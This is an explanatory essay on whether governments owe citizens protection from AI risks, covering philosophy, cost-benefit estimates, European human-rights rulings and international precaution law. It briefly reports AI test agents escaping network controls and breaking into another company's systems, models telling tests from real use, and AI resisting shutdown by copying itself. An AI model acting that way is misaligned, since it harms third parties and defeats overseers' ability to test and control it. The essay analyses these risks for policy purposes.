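# The duty of governments to protect citizens from AI risks, and the problem of states that neglect it

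## What a duty to protect means and when a state neglects it

On 16 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in New York that protecting citizens is "the first responsibility of any government", and that this duty covers the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* reports this remark and the opposing view of US President Donald Trump, who had said two days earlier that the United States already has guardrails in place. Trump had also called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. In these remarks, the two men disagreed about how large the danger is and whether any government is failing to protect people from it, but neither denied that governments owe people protection.

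States have long protected their citizens by inspecting kitchens, certifying aircraft and deciding which medicines pharmacists may sell. Guterres drew on that record when he told the Security Council on 24 November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers had to answer for what they built (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a harder case because few governments have a developer of such models on their territory and the science of testing them is young. A government can therefore agree with Guterres and still not know what he is asking it to do.

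### Four terms

The duty to protect is a state's obligation to prevent private actors and hazards from harming people, in addition to not harming them itself. For example, a state acts on this duty when it requires landlords to install fire exits. The similar phrase "responsibility to protect" is narrower and refers to the commitment world leaders made in 2005 to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Guterres restated that commitment in the United Nations' *Amid Rise in Conflicts, Impunity for International Law Violations, Responsibility to Protect*. A person can complain that a state has neglected its duty to protect without showing that any of these crimes occurred.

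Human rights lawyers use the term positive obligation for a duty to take active steps, such as passing laws, supervising or warning. For example, a state that lets private hospitals operate must set standards for them and have a way to find out why a patient died. European judges have extended such obligations to natural and industrial hazards, in rulings covered in the next section.

Due diligence is the standard of reasonable effort by which courts judge a state, whether or not harm follows. A state neglects a risk when it fails to take reasonable steps against it, provided the government knows of the risk or ought to know of it. The standard includes risks a government ought to know of because it could otherwise escape blame by declining to look. For example, a government that inspects its dams and repairs the weak ones has shown due diligence even if a freak flood breaks one of them.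 A government that never inspects its dams has not, even if no flood comes for twenty years. Similarly, a state can neglect the risks of AI before any disaster happens, and a disaster alone does not prove neglect.

The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when harm could be serious or irreversible. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals they suspected of destroying the ozone layer before scientists had worked out how much of the Antarctic ozone hole those chemicals had caused. The version in the Rio Declaration of 1992 is mild, because it covers only cost-effective measures and leaves governments free to weigh them.

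A much stronger version, for harms that allow no recovery, appears in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). It treats complete and permanent destruction as an infinite harm. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is also infinite, so no finite gain can outweigh it. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares gains and losses weighted by their probabilities, then no longer works. But the argument applies to any probability, however tiny. Refusing a technology can also carry a small chance of ruin, for example from a pandemic that a better tool might have stopped. In that case the expected harm is infinite whether the technology is accepted or refused, and the rule cannot be used to choose. The mild version is more useful for judging governments.

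### Why a government would owe protection at all

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in fear of violent death, so they hand the right to govern themselves to a sovereign who keeps the peace. They owe obedience for as long as the sovereign is able to protect them, but they cannot enforce that protection, because the sovereign is not a party to the covenant and answers only to God for their safety. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke described government as a trust. People give up power so that government will preserve their lives, liberties and estates, and Locke held that rulers forfeit the trust when they manifestly neglect that end as well as when they act against it. Critics of inactive governments can therefore draw on Locke to argue that neglect is a wrong in itself. Neither philosopher settled how remote a danger has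 to be before a ruler may leave it alone.

The American philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that physical security is a basic right because nobody can enjoy any other right while someone can credibly threaten them with murder or assault. Each basic right creates duties to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those who have lost it. The right guarantees protection against what Shue calls standard threats, which are common, serious and remediable. AI-assisted fraud and break-ins at hospitals easily meet this test. A model that escapes all human control is a harder case, since nobody can call the event common. One could argue that a threat is standard enough if informed people foresee it, but that extends Shue's test, and a sceptic may reject the extension.

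In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether prevention passes the ordinary cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety, an argument that requires neither a contract nor a right. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining published estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, 5% for nuclear war), they get a risk of at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade. They project that a package of measures, including vaccine prototypes, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

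- With fewer than 9 billion people alive, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9.
- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year gives $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

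The $7 million is the lowest value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation uses. Economists derive such values from what people will pay, or what extra wages they require, for small changes in their risk of dying. The benefit is therefore $646 billion, compared with a cost of $400 billion, and Shulman and Thornley estimate that about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans alive in 2025. They chose cautious inputs throughout. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they think more realistic, the benefit is over twenty times the cost.

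The result depends on the estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it with a thought experiment: among a thousand worlds that fit our evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is a low bar, and on the cautious inputs the package would still break even at about 0.06 points. The AI share of the bill is small, up to $10 billion, and on the same arithmetic it pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000. But the calculation covers spending on research and institutions. A law that holds back a model also deprives the public of whatever the model would have done for it, and Shulman and Thornley grant that very cautious regulation could deprive people of consumer goods and cures. The calculation therefore supports paying for AI testing much more firmly than it supports a ban.

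An older tradition holds that a government's first duty is restraint, above all not injuring its own people. The state has police, prisons and tax collectors, so its abuses reach further than a company's. A poor state can refrain from harm as fully as a rich one. Protection, however, has no natural limit, because each new danger can be used to justify another licence or database. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick allowed the state to protect people against force, theft and fraud, enforce contracts, and do little else. American courts have also generally found that the Constitution does not require the government to protect people from private harm.

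Belief in a minimal state is only a limited objection to a duty to protect citizens from AI risks. Even Nozick's minimal state protects people from theft, and using AI to break into someone's computers is close to theft. Shue also argued that a right not to be assaulted is worth little without police, courts and the taxes that pay for them, so a state cannot secure that right merely by refraining from assault. But a government could abuse the power to license AI models to control research and speech. This is a serious objection to sweeping controls, though it hardly applies to a duty to test, inform or warn.

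### What governments have been told

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks include lost jobs and weakened human judgement. Criminals already use these systems, but Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current models lacked the capabilities for loss of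 control. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Australia, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, nominated advisers to the project, so those governments cannot easily claim to be unaware of the risks. However, the advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report recommends no policy.

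The breach of July 2026 happened too late to be included in that evidence. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The AI agents (models that act on a task with little supervision) got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had set. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day, went public on 21 July and later called the episode a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). METR, an independent research institute, found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack,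 according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An independent researcher traced probing by the agents back to 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, though he and others found no evidence that this first effort got in. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. The company stressed that the test conditions differed from those of its products, which limits what the breach proves about ordinary use. The May date matters more for governments, because a government that relies on developers to report incidents can learn only what the developers have noticed.

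### Why states do not act

Some states have no AI specialists, no money to hire them and no legal right to examine a model that a foreign company built. Richer countries can lack the means too. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a summary by the UN's regional information office (UNRIC), quotes a June 2026 warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that the technology is outpacing "governments' ability to adapt". Because due diligence requires only reasonable effort, a lack of means excuses a good deal, but not a failure to take steps that need few resources, such as giving one official the job, reading the published evidence and asking better-equipped states for help.

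Inattention is different, because the government could have looked and did not. No minister has asked for an assessment, and no office is responsible for one. Outsiders find this hard to prove because it leaves few documents. The test of what a government ought to know helps them. By December 2026 that test has become demanding for cyberattacks, after an international assessment and a break-in that newspapers covered around the world. The evidence on loss of control is thinner, so a government can more easily say that it saw nothing definite.

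Considered inaction is a decision not to regulate, made after weighing the risk. Even when it is wrong, it differs from inattention. The best argument for it is what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early can entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Policymakers also weigh the risks of AI against the risks of regulating it. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* describes this practice and cites the Trump administration's 2025 call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". A considered decision can be hard to tell from an excuse, but it helps if the government publishes its reasons and states what would make it reconsider. A government that weighed the matter in 2025 and has not reopened it since the July breach is drifting towards inattention, however careful its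 first decision was.

Other governments rely on someone else to act. A state with no frontier developer may reason that only the developer's home country can inspect the laboratory, which is largely true. Cost also encourages reliance on others. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut catastrophic risk by 0.1 points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth the money for a coalition that shared the cost, though each member would like the others to pay. Guterres said that AI's risks do not stop at borders and that global coordination is indispensable, but in the same remarks, reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told governments to assume their own responsibilities. Relying on another state is reasonable only while that state is doing the work. Even then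 it covers only part of the duty, because no foreign regulator will secure a country's hospitals or plan for its emergencies.

A government can have several of these reasons at once, and its ministers may give the most respectable one. Four questions help to tell the reasons apart in the country cases.

1. What did the government know, and when? Its own assessments, the warnings of its experts and its part in international work all count, as do published facts that it could have read.
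2. What means did it have? Money and staff matter here, and so does legal access to the models. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests models and studies their risks, is the clearest sign that a state had somebody able to look.
3. What did it do? A statute is only one possible answer. Testing, warnings, incident reporting and spending on defence can discharge part of the duty, and a law that nobody enforces discharges very little of it.
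4. Who can hold it to account? A court may hear a claim, or a parliament, an auditor or another state may press for answers. Voters can punish neglect too, but they usually see it only after the harm has arrived.

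## How European courts judged governments that ignored known hazards

For decades, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has decided when a government should have known about a danger and what it should then have done. It hears complaints that one of the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life, and Article 8 protects private life, family life and the home. The Court reads both articles as imposing positive obligations, meaning that a state must act to protect people as well as refrain from harming them. A state can therefore break either article by failing to control a hazard that a company, a criminal gang or the weather has created. Two cases about waste show how the judges reason, and a lawyer suing a government over a neglected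 AI risk would probably start with them.

### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

In the early 1970s several districts of Istanbul began dumping household waste on a hillside in Ümraniye, under the authority of the city council. The nearest built-up area was then about 3.5 kilometres away. Over the next twenty years poor families built homes without permits closer and closer to the dump. The authorities passed amnesties for illegal building, collected council tax from the residents and charged them for public services. Maşallah Öneryıldız built a house there in 1988 and lived in it with twelve relatives.

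In April 1991 Ümraniye's district council asked a court to appoint experts to gather evidence for a lawsuit against the city and the other districts that used the rubbish tip. The experts reported on 7 May that homes stood fifty metres from the refuse, that the rotting waste gave off methane, and that the site had no means of preventing an explosion, adding "May God preserve us." The city and the other councils had the report by 27 May. Three of them applied to have it set aside on procedural grounds, then let the matter lapse. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the councils to bring the tip up to legal standards, but the city council resisted. When Ümraniye's mayor asked a court in August 1992 to close the tip temporarily, the city council opposed him, arguing that his own council had never done anything to clean it up.

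On the morning of 28 April 1993 the methane exploded. A landslide of refuse buried some ten houses and killed thirty-nine people, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives.

Turkish investigators quickly divided the blame into eighths, assigning two each to the city council, the district council and the residents, one to the environment ministry, and one to the national government for its amnesties. A criminal court convicted the two mayors of negligence in office and gave each a suspended fine equivalent to €9.70. An administrative court awarded Öneryıldız and his three surviving sons about €2,285, which the authorities never paid.

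In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), Turkey defended itself before the European Court of Human Rights with arguments that almost any government accused of neglect could use. It denied that the danger had been immediate. It said that if states had to answer for every accident, anybody living near an airport or a nuclear power station could claim a violation. It argued that moving the rubbish tip and rehousing thousands of people would have taken years of planning and a great deal of money. It also said that Öneryıldız had knowingly built an illegal house next to the tip.

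The judges replied that Article 2 covers any activity, public or private, that may endanger lives. A state needs rules on the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. The departments in charge of the tip must have known about methane, since Turkish regulations dealt with it specifically. Various authorities also had the warning in writing from May 1991. They therefore knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the people living nearby.

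The judges took the argument about cost more seriously. They agreed that they should not choose Istanbul's housing policy or impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. But the city did not need to move the tip. It could have installed a gas-extraction system, which the regulations already required and which would not have diverted excessive resources. Öneryıldız had chosen to live near the tip, but officials had left him undisturbed for almost five years, and Turkey could not show that anyone had told residents about the danger. The judges added that a warning would not have been enough without practical measures to make the site safer.

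All seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber, which rehears the Court's most important cases, found that Turkey had failed to protect the victims' lives. By sixteen votes to one, they found a further violation in the criminal proceedings, because the trial had considered negligence in office but not responsibility for the deaths. The dissenting judge, Rıza Türmen, objected that the residents' own conduct had been an essential cause, and that the Court should not review which article of the criminal code a national court applies. The Court awarded the family €146,500, plus $2,000 for the funerals.

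### Toxic waste near Naples

It is harder to prove that pollution killed someone than that an explosion did, because cancer has many causes and may appear decades after exposure. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide what a state owes people who cannot prove that a hazard made them ill.

The case concerned ninety municipalities in the provinces of Naples and Caserta, home to about 2.9 million people. Organised criminal groups, businesses and ordinary residents dumped, buried and burned waste there, including hazardous industrial waste from northern Italy. An environmental organisation named the area the "Land of Fires" in 2003, after the columns of toxic smoke over its fields, as Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025) explains. The record of official knowledge was long:

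- In 1996 a parliamentary commission found that the authorities had known of illegal dumping and burial since at least 1988 and had no plan to supervise or clean up the sites. It also cited a local health authority's report that cancer death rates had doubled in thirty-five municipalities.
- In 1997 a member of one of the criminal groups described the trade to parliament. The state kept his testimony secret until 2013.
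- Between 2000 and 2002 the regional environment agency discovered about 980 illegal tips.
- In 2004 researchers published studies showing raised cancer mortality in parts of the region.
- In 2011 the US Navy issued precautions to its own personnel living there.
- In December 2013 the government ordered officials to map the contaminated farmland.

Italy accepted that dioxins and heavy metals are dangerous, but argued that nobody had scientifically proved a link between the pollution and any particular applicant's disease. The judges answered that the applicants did not need such proof. The risk to life was serious, genuine and ascertainable because the applicants had lived for years in places that the state itself had listed as polluted, and the pollution had been "omnipresent and unavoidable" for decades. In line with a precautionary approach, uncertainty about one person's health did not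 remove the state's duty to protect, because investigating the risk was among the most important parts of that duty. Otherwise a state could use its own failure to investigate as a defence.

This reasoning applies to some AI risks better than others. In Campania, everybody accepted that the substances could kill, and the uncertainty was about who would fall ill. Governments also know that AI models can break into computers, but not whose computers will be attacked. Experts disagree, however, about whether humans will lose control of AI at all. A court could still require a state to investigate the possibility, but the Italian case gives less support for requiring anything more.

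The Court then looked for a systematic and coordinated response from Italy. It found no systematic attempt to identify the polluted areas before 2013, and that year's order covered only farmland and irrigation water. Eight years later, officials had still not assessed some plots. Across the whole region, including sites polluted in other ways, they had finished decontaminating 3% of the listed sites and had not started a procedure for about 70%. Even a parliamentary commission had failed to obtain a reliable account of the clean-up. The judges credited Italy with considerable progress in cancer screening. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *In the Land of Fires, Italy has violated the right to life* nevertheless lists insufficient screening among the failings, along with inadequate criminal penalties, slow decontamination and lack of information.

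According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), the Court unanimously found a violation and told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up an independent monitoring mechanism and establish a public information platform. Italy must do so within two years of the judgment becoming final, so the deadline falls in 2027 at the earliest. The Court used its pilot-judgment procedure, in which it identifies a failing that affects many people and prescribes general remedies, and it postponed its decision on compensation.

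*Putting Out Fires* (2025), a note by London barristers at FTB Chambers, describes the judgment as the Court's first finding of an Article 2 violation in an environmental pollution case. Heri's *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* (2025) also highlights its focus on the right to life. Sommardal's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) contrasts it with earlier cases about waste in Campania. The Court decided those cases under Article 8, and Italy had asked it to do the same here. The choice of article may matter less in practice than in principle, because the Court accepts that the duties under Articles 2 and 8 largely overlap for dangerous activities.

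### The test, step by step

Applicants must first show that they are victims, which usually means that the state's failure directly affected them. The judges then consider the merits in five steps.

1. **Knowledge.** The judges ask whether the authorities knew of the danger or ought to have known of it. A written warning from official experts normally answers the question. Without one, they can ask whether the department in charge could plausibly have missed the danger.
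2. **Real risk.** The threat to life must be serious, genuine and ascertainable. It must also be imminent, which means close in place and time. As the Italian case shows, a danger that unfolds over decades can count as imminent for people who live in the middle of it.
3. **Reasonable measures.** The state needs laws that deter the dangerous conduct and officials who enforce them. It must also investigate the risk, take practical steps against it and give people the information they need to judge it for themselves. The standard is due diligence.
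4. **Margin of appreciation.** The state may choose among suitable measures according to its priorities and resources. The judges check whether it acted in good time, consistently and with diligence that matched the seriousness of the threat.
5. **Remedy.** After deaths from a dangerous activity, the state must open an independent investigation without waiting for the families to ask, and the families must have a way to obtain compensation. Officials may also have to face prosecution if they fully realised the likely consequences and still failed to use their powers. An error of judgement or mere carelessness does not reach that level.

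Most of the argument in a real case concerns the third and fourth steps, because few governments do literally nothing.

### How the margin widens and narrows

The European Court of Human Rights gives states more leeway over natural hazards than over dangerous human activities. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), which concerned mudslides that struck the town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus in July 2000, the Court held that it should be especially reluctant to burden a state over a natural event beyond human control. It still ruled against Russia, because mudslides were a regular danger in Tyrnauz and officials had neither repaired a damaged protective dam nor set up observation posts, though a state institute had asked them to do both. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court cited *Budayeva* for the general rule that the extent of the duty depends on the source of the threat, the kind of risk and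 how far anyone can reduce it.

AI is man-made, which suggests that governments should have a narrower margin of discretion. That is a fair conclusion for a country that hosts a developer and could regulate it, much as Istanbul authorised its own rubbish tip. A small country exposed only to models built abroad is closer to the position of the authorities in Tyrnauz. It cannot stop the hazard at its source, but it can maintain its defences, as those authorities could have repaired the town's dam.

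*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) concerned a risk spread across the whole population that no single state causes. An association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which exposes them to dangerous heatwaves. The Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one. It left Switzerland wide discretion over how to cut emissions, but much less over whether to set adequate targets and keep to them. It also rejected the argument that one country's emissions make little difference to the global total. Lawyers who argue that the risk of human extinction already obliges states to regulate AI can cite that point.

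Applying the Swiss ruling to AI raises two difficulties. The judges could compare Swiss law with carbon budgets and internationally agreed temperature limits, but no comparable measure exists for a safe level of AI risk. The ruling on who may sue is also narrow. The Court rejected the complaints of four individual women because climate change had not affected them severely enough to make them victims, and let only the association proceed. In the Italian case, it refused to extend that permission to environmental associations, holding that the permission applied only to climate change.

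Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a limit on the state's duty to protect citizens in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The authorities had permitted construction of a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A lower court feared that the technology was so dangerous that parliament needed to legislate for it in more detail. The Constitutional Court disagreed and upheld a law that allowed officials to license a reactor even when nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The remaining possibility of harm is called residual risk, or *Restrisiko*. Rybski explains in a chapter on the concept that citizens must accept residual risk as part of living in a society, provided that the legal framework meets the court's conditions. He adds that the concept is controversial but that the court has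 applied it consistently.

The judges read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring the best possible protection, and a lower probability of an accident the worse its consequences would be. Under this rule, a one-in-a-million chance of a local fire might be acceptable when the same chance of a national catastrophe is not. The rule still lets a government choose, unlike the previous section's argument, which treats ruin as an infinite harm. But the judges drew the rule from a statute about nuclear power, so a claimant could not assume that it applies to AI.

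Another part of the decision rests on the constitution itself and would be easier to apply elsewhere. The German court held that every organ of the state must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time, and that the legislature may have to reopen a decision when unforeseen developments call it into question. It also held that courts should not replace the judgement of elected politicians with their own when the future is uncertain. Politicians eventually settled the matter. The Kalkar reactor was complete by 1985 but never went into operation, and the federal government abandoned it in 1991.

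### The Council of Europe's guidance on AI

The Council of Europe has begun to apply this case law to AI in a handbook for its member states. One chapter, *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, covers the Convention and the European Social Charter, a companion treaty on social rights. Neither treaty directly binds a private company that performs no public function, so nobody can sue an AI developer in Strasbourg, but a person can bring a claim against a state that failed to prevent or address harm a company caused.

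According to the handbook, states must protect people from such harm through mandatory human rights due diligence for companies, effective regulation, and oversight throughout the life of an AI system. They may have to warn the public about dangerous activities, and this duty covers risks that have not yet materialised. The Council expects states to have a margin of appreciation in regulating commercial AI, but suggests that it could be "significantly limited" when systems pose serious risks to human rights.

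The handbook's standard of causation would also help a claimant. The Council cites *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a case about children whom social services had failed to protect from abuse, to explain that a state is responsible if it failed to take reasonably available measures that had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. The claimant does not have to prove that the measures would have worked.

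Another chapter, the Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, covers the steps a state must take, within its resources and capacities, against foreseeable risks. These may include assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, which the Council's separate AI treaty also requires. Under a 2008 judgment on British police storage of DNA and fingerprints, a state that claims to pioneer a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance between the technology's benefits and people's rights.

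The handbook is non-binding guidance. The Council's examples of AI harm are algorithmic bias and opaque decisions, and the technology rulings it lists concern surveillance, biometric data, facial recognition and the internet. The Council expects the Court to apply the Convention to AI, but it cites no judgment about a dangerous AI model.

### A hospital attack put through the test

Suppose a member state's AI safety institute tests several frontier models and tells the health minister in writing that the models can break into the networks of hospitals it names. For two years ministers neither act nor give a reason. A criminal gang then uses one of the models to lock the computers at three of those hospitals. Doctors lose access to patient records, ambulances have to drive further, and several patients die. Their families sue, lose in the national courts and apply to the European Court of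 Human Rights.

The claimants' strongest argument is that the government knew of the danger. The state's own experts gave the warning, which identified the hospitals and reached the responsible minister. At Ümraniye, too, almost two years passed between the warning and the deaths. The government might say that other officials disputed the findings, but that defence failed for Istanbul, whose lawyers never pursued their challenge.

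The families can show a real risk, but whether it was imminent is open to argument. The residents of Ümraniye lived beneath the rubbish tip every day, whereas hospital patients change from week to week and nobody can predict the date of an attack. The government would argue that it faced only a general threat of crime. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), which concerned a man killed by prisoners on leave, the Court accepted that a state can owe protection to the public at large but found no violation. The families' best answer is that the institute's list narrows the danger to particular buildings, much as Italy's official list of municipalities defined the people at risk in Campania.

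The case then depends heavily on which measures the families say were missing. They could argue that the government should have stopped the developer from releasing the model, but that argument is weak if the developer is foreign, if the gang could easily have used another model, or if the ban would also have deprived hospitals of useful software. They would have a much stronger case if they argued that the government should have made hospitals keep offline backups, repair known security flaws and rehearse working on paper. Like the gas-extraction system, these measures are ordinary, affordable and within the state's existing powers. They also protect against criminals who do not use AI. A victory on this basis would therefore establish a duty to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks but decide very little about regulating frontier AI.

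The government's best defence would be a policy choice, if it had made one. The minister could have read the warning, published a decision to secure the twenty largest hospitals first, and set a date for the rest. If the gang had then attacked a smaller hospital, the Court would probably have accepted the order of priorities, even if it proved mistaken. The margin of appreciation exists to allow for deliberate delays of this kind. After two years of silence, there is no decision for the judges to respect. The government would have to rely on its general spending on cybersecurity, and the Italian judgment suggests that scattered measures without a plan would not satisfy the Court.

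Individual claims are most likely to fail on causation. The families must link the missing measures to the attack and the attack to each death. The "real prospect" standard helps with the first link, since backups often let a hospital recover within days. The second is harder to prove. In 2020 hackers disabled systems at Düsseldorf's university hospital, and a woman died after her ambulance had to go to another city. German prosecutors opened a homicide inquiry and dropped it after concluding that she would probably have died anyway. The standard of proof is higher in criminal cases, but a court in Strasbourg would look at similar medical evidence. The Italian judgment excused living applicants from proving that pollution had caused a disease, but that case concerned exposure to a continuing danger. Families who seek compensation for a particular death may still have to show what caused it.

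The relatives of the dead patients would count as victims. A patient who survived might also count if the attack had clearly put their life at risk, because Article 2 covers people who come close to death. But a citizen who read a leaked copy of the warning and sued before any attack would probably fail, as would a campaign group suing on the public's behalf. In the Italian case, the Court rejected claims from the associations and from individuals who could not prove that they or their relatives had lived in the affected municipalities. Applicants must also try the national courts first, then apply within four months of the final decision. These rules make Article 2 most useful to people whom the state has already failed to protect.

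If the families won, the Court could award them money and, as it did with Italy, tell the state to adopt a plan, have it independently monitored, and inform the public. Ministers who had ignored a written warning for two years might also face a criminal investigation, although a prosecutor would need evidence that they fully understood what could happen. The Court would be unlikely to dictate what the state's AI law says. The families would also wait a long time for a judgment. Öneryıldız got his final judgment more than eleven years after the explosion, and the Italian applicants, who complained in 2014 and 2015, waited about ten.

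## The argument that international law already obliges states to regulate AI

The European Court's rulings do not bind the United States or China, where companies have built most frontier AI models. Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong make a much wider claim, that every state in the world already has a duty to regulate AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, base this duty on the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

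1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the probability is not zero.
2. Precaution, which rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, is a general principle of international law. It applies to dangerous technology as well as to the environment.
3. The right to life obliges states to take active steps against threats to life, including uncertain threats and those that private companies create.
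4. Every state must therefore assess the risk of extinction from AI and set up a legal framework for licensing and supervising the technology.

If they are right, a government that ignores the danger is already breaking the law, and nobody has to negotiate a treaty first.

### How uncertain a risk can be

Druzin and colleagues distinguish two technical problems. The control problem is whether people could stop an AI more intelligent than themselves. The alignment problem is whether the AI would pursue the goals that people intended. If people kept control of a misaligned AI, they could correct it. If they lost control of a well-aligned AI, they would lose much of their power, but it would still act in their interests. The worst outcome requires both failures at once. Humanity might get only one attempt, because an AI that resisted being switched off could copy itself across the internet.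 Druzin and colleagues therefore think it is unsafe to wait for proof. Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when he made the same point about climate change on behalf of small island states in 1991.

But a "not zero" threshold would extend the duty to nearly every new technology, since almost any of them has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe. International bodies have set the threshold higher. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, advising on deep-sea mining, said that states must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, refers to "reasonably foreseeable" threats.

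The evidence that AI meets this higher threshold is mostly expert opinion. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, in which more than a third agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The respondents judged whether such a catastrophe was plausible, so the survey is weak evidence of how probable one is. But it helps to meet the test set by the law of the sea judges, which was plausibility.

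Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. The Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group, dismissed the threat as "speculative fiction" when it opposed a California AI safety bill. Trade law gives some support to a government that sides with the worried scientists. In a 2001 ruling on France's ban on asbestos, the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from a qualified and respected source. But the ruling only allowed France to act, so a government that prefers the majority opinion, or finds no majority, can reply that the ruling doesn't oblige it to do the same.

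### The legal status of precaution

International law comes mainly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from custom, which is what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. It also includes general principles that states recognise as law. No treaty on AI deals specifically with extinction, so Druzin and colleagues' argument depends on precaution being binding as custom or a general principle.

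The precautionary principle has a good deal of support in international law. Treaties on the ozone layer, the climate, biodiversity, fish stocks and toxic chemicals all refer to precaution. The 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining described "a trend" towards making it part of customary law. An EU court has recognised it as a general principle of EU law that also covers health and consumer safety.

Their footnotes contain the contrary evidence. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges said that the precautionary principle, at least outside environmental law, still awaited "authoritative formulation". In a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, a WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle covers only the environment.

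Druzin and colleagues reply that precaution was always meant to protect people. The Stockholm Declaration of 1972 called both the natural and the man-made environment essential to human rights, including the right to life, and the Rio Declaration of 1992 placed human beings "at the centre" of its concerns. This is a good reason for states to extend the principle to AI, but it does not show that they have done so. Druzin and colleagues also find that existing regulations fail to address extinction, and a sceptic can object that if almost every state is breaking a supposed custom, perhaps the custom does not exist. Their best answer is that a general rule applies to new facts without a new agreement, just as the law of negligence applied to the first motor cars.

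Lawyers who accept the precautionary principle still disagree about what it requires. James Crawford, whose textbook on international law is a standard work, wrote that it can imply that precautionary regulation is justified. On that reading, the principle would mainly help a state defend its restrictions on foreign AI products against a trade complaint. Judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further in 2011, holding that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards a plausible risk. The European Court of Human Rights also relied on the principle in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), finding that Romania had failed to assess the hazards of a gold-processing plant and inform the public. The case for a duty to regulate AI depends on this more demanding reading. The reading has respectable legal authority, but nearly all of that authority concerns pollution.

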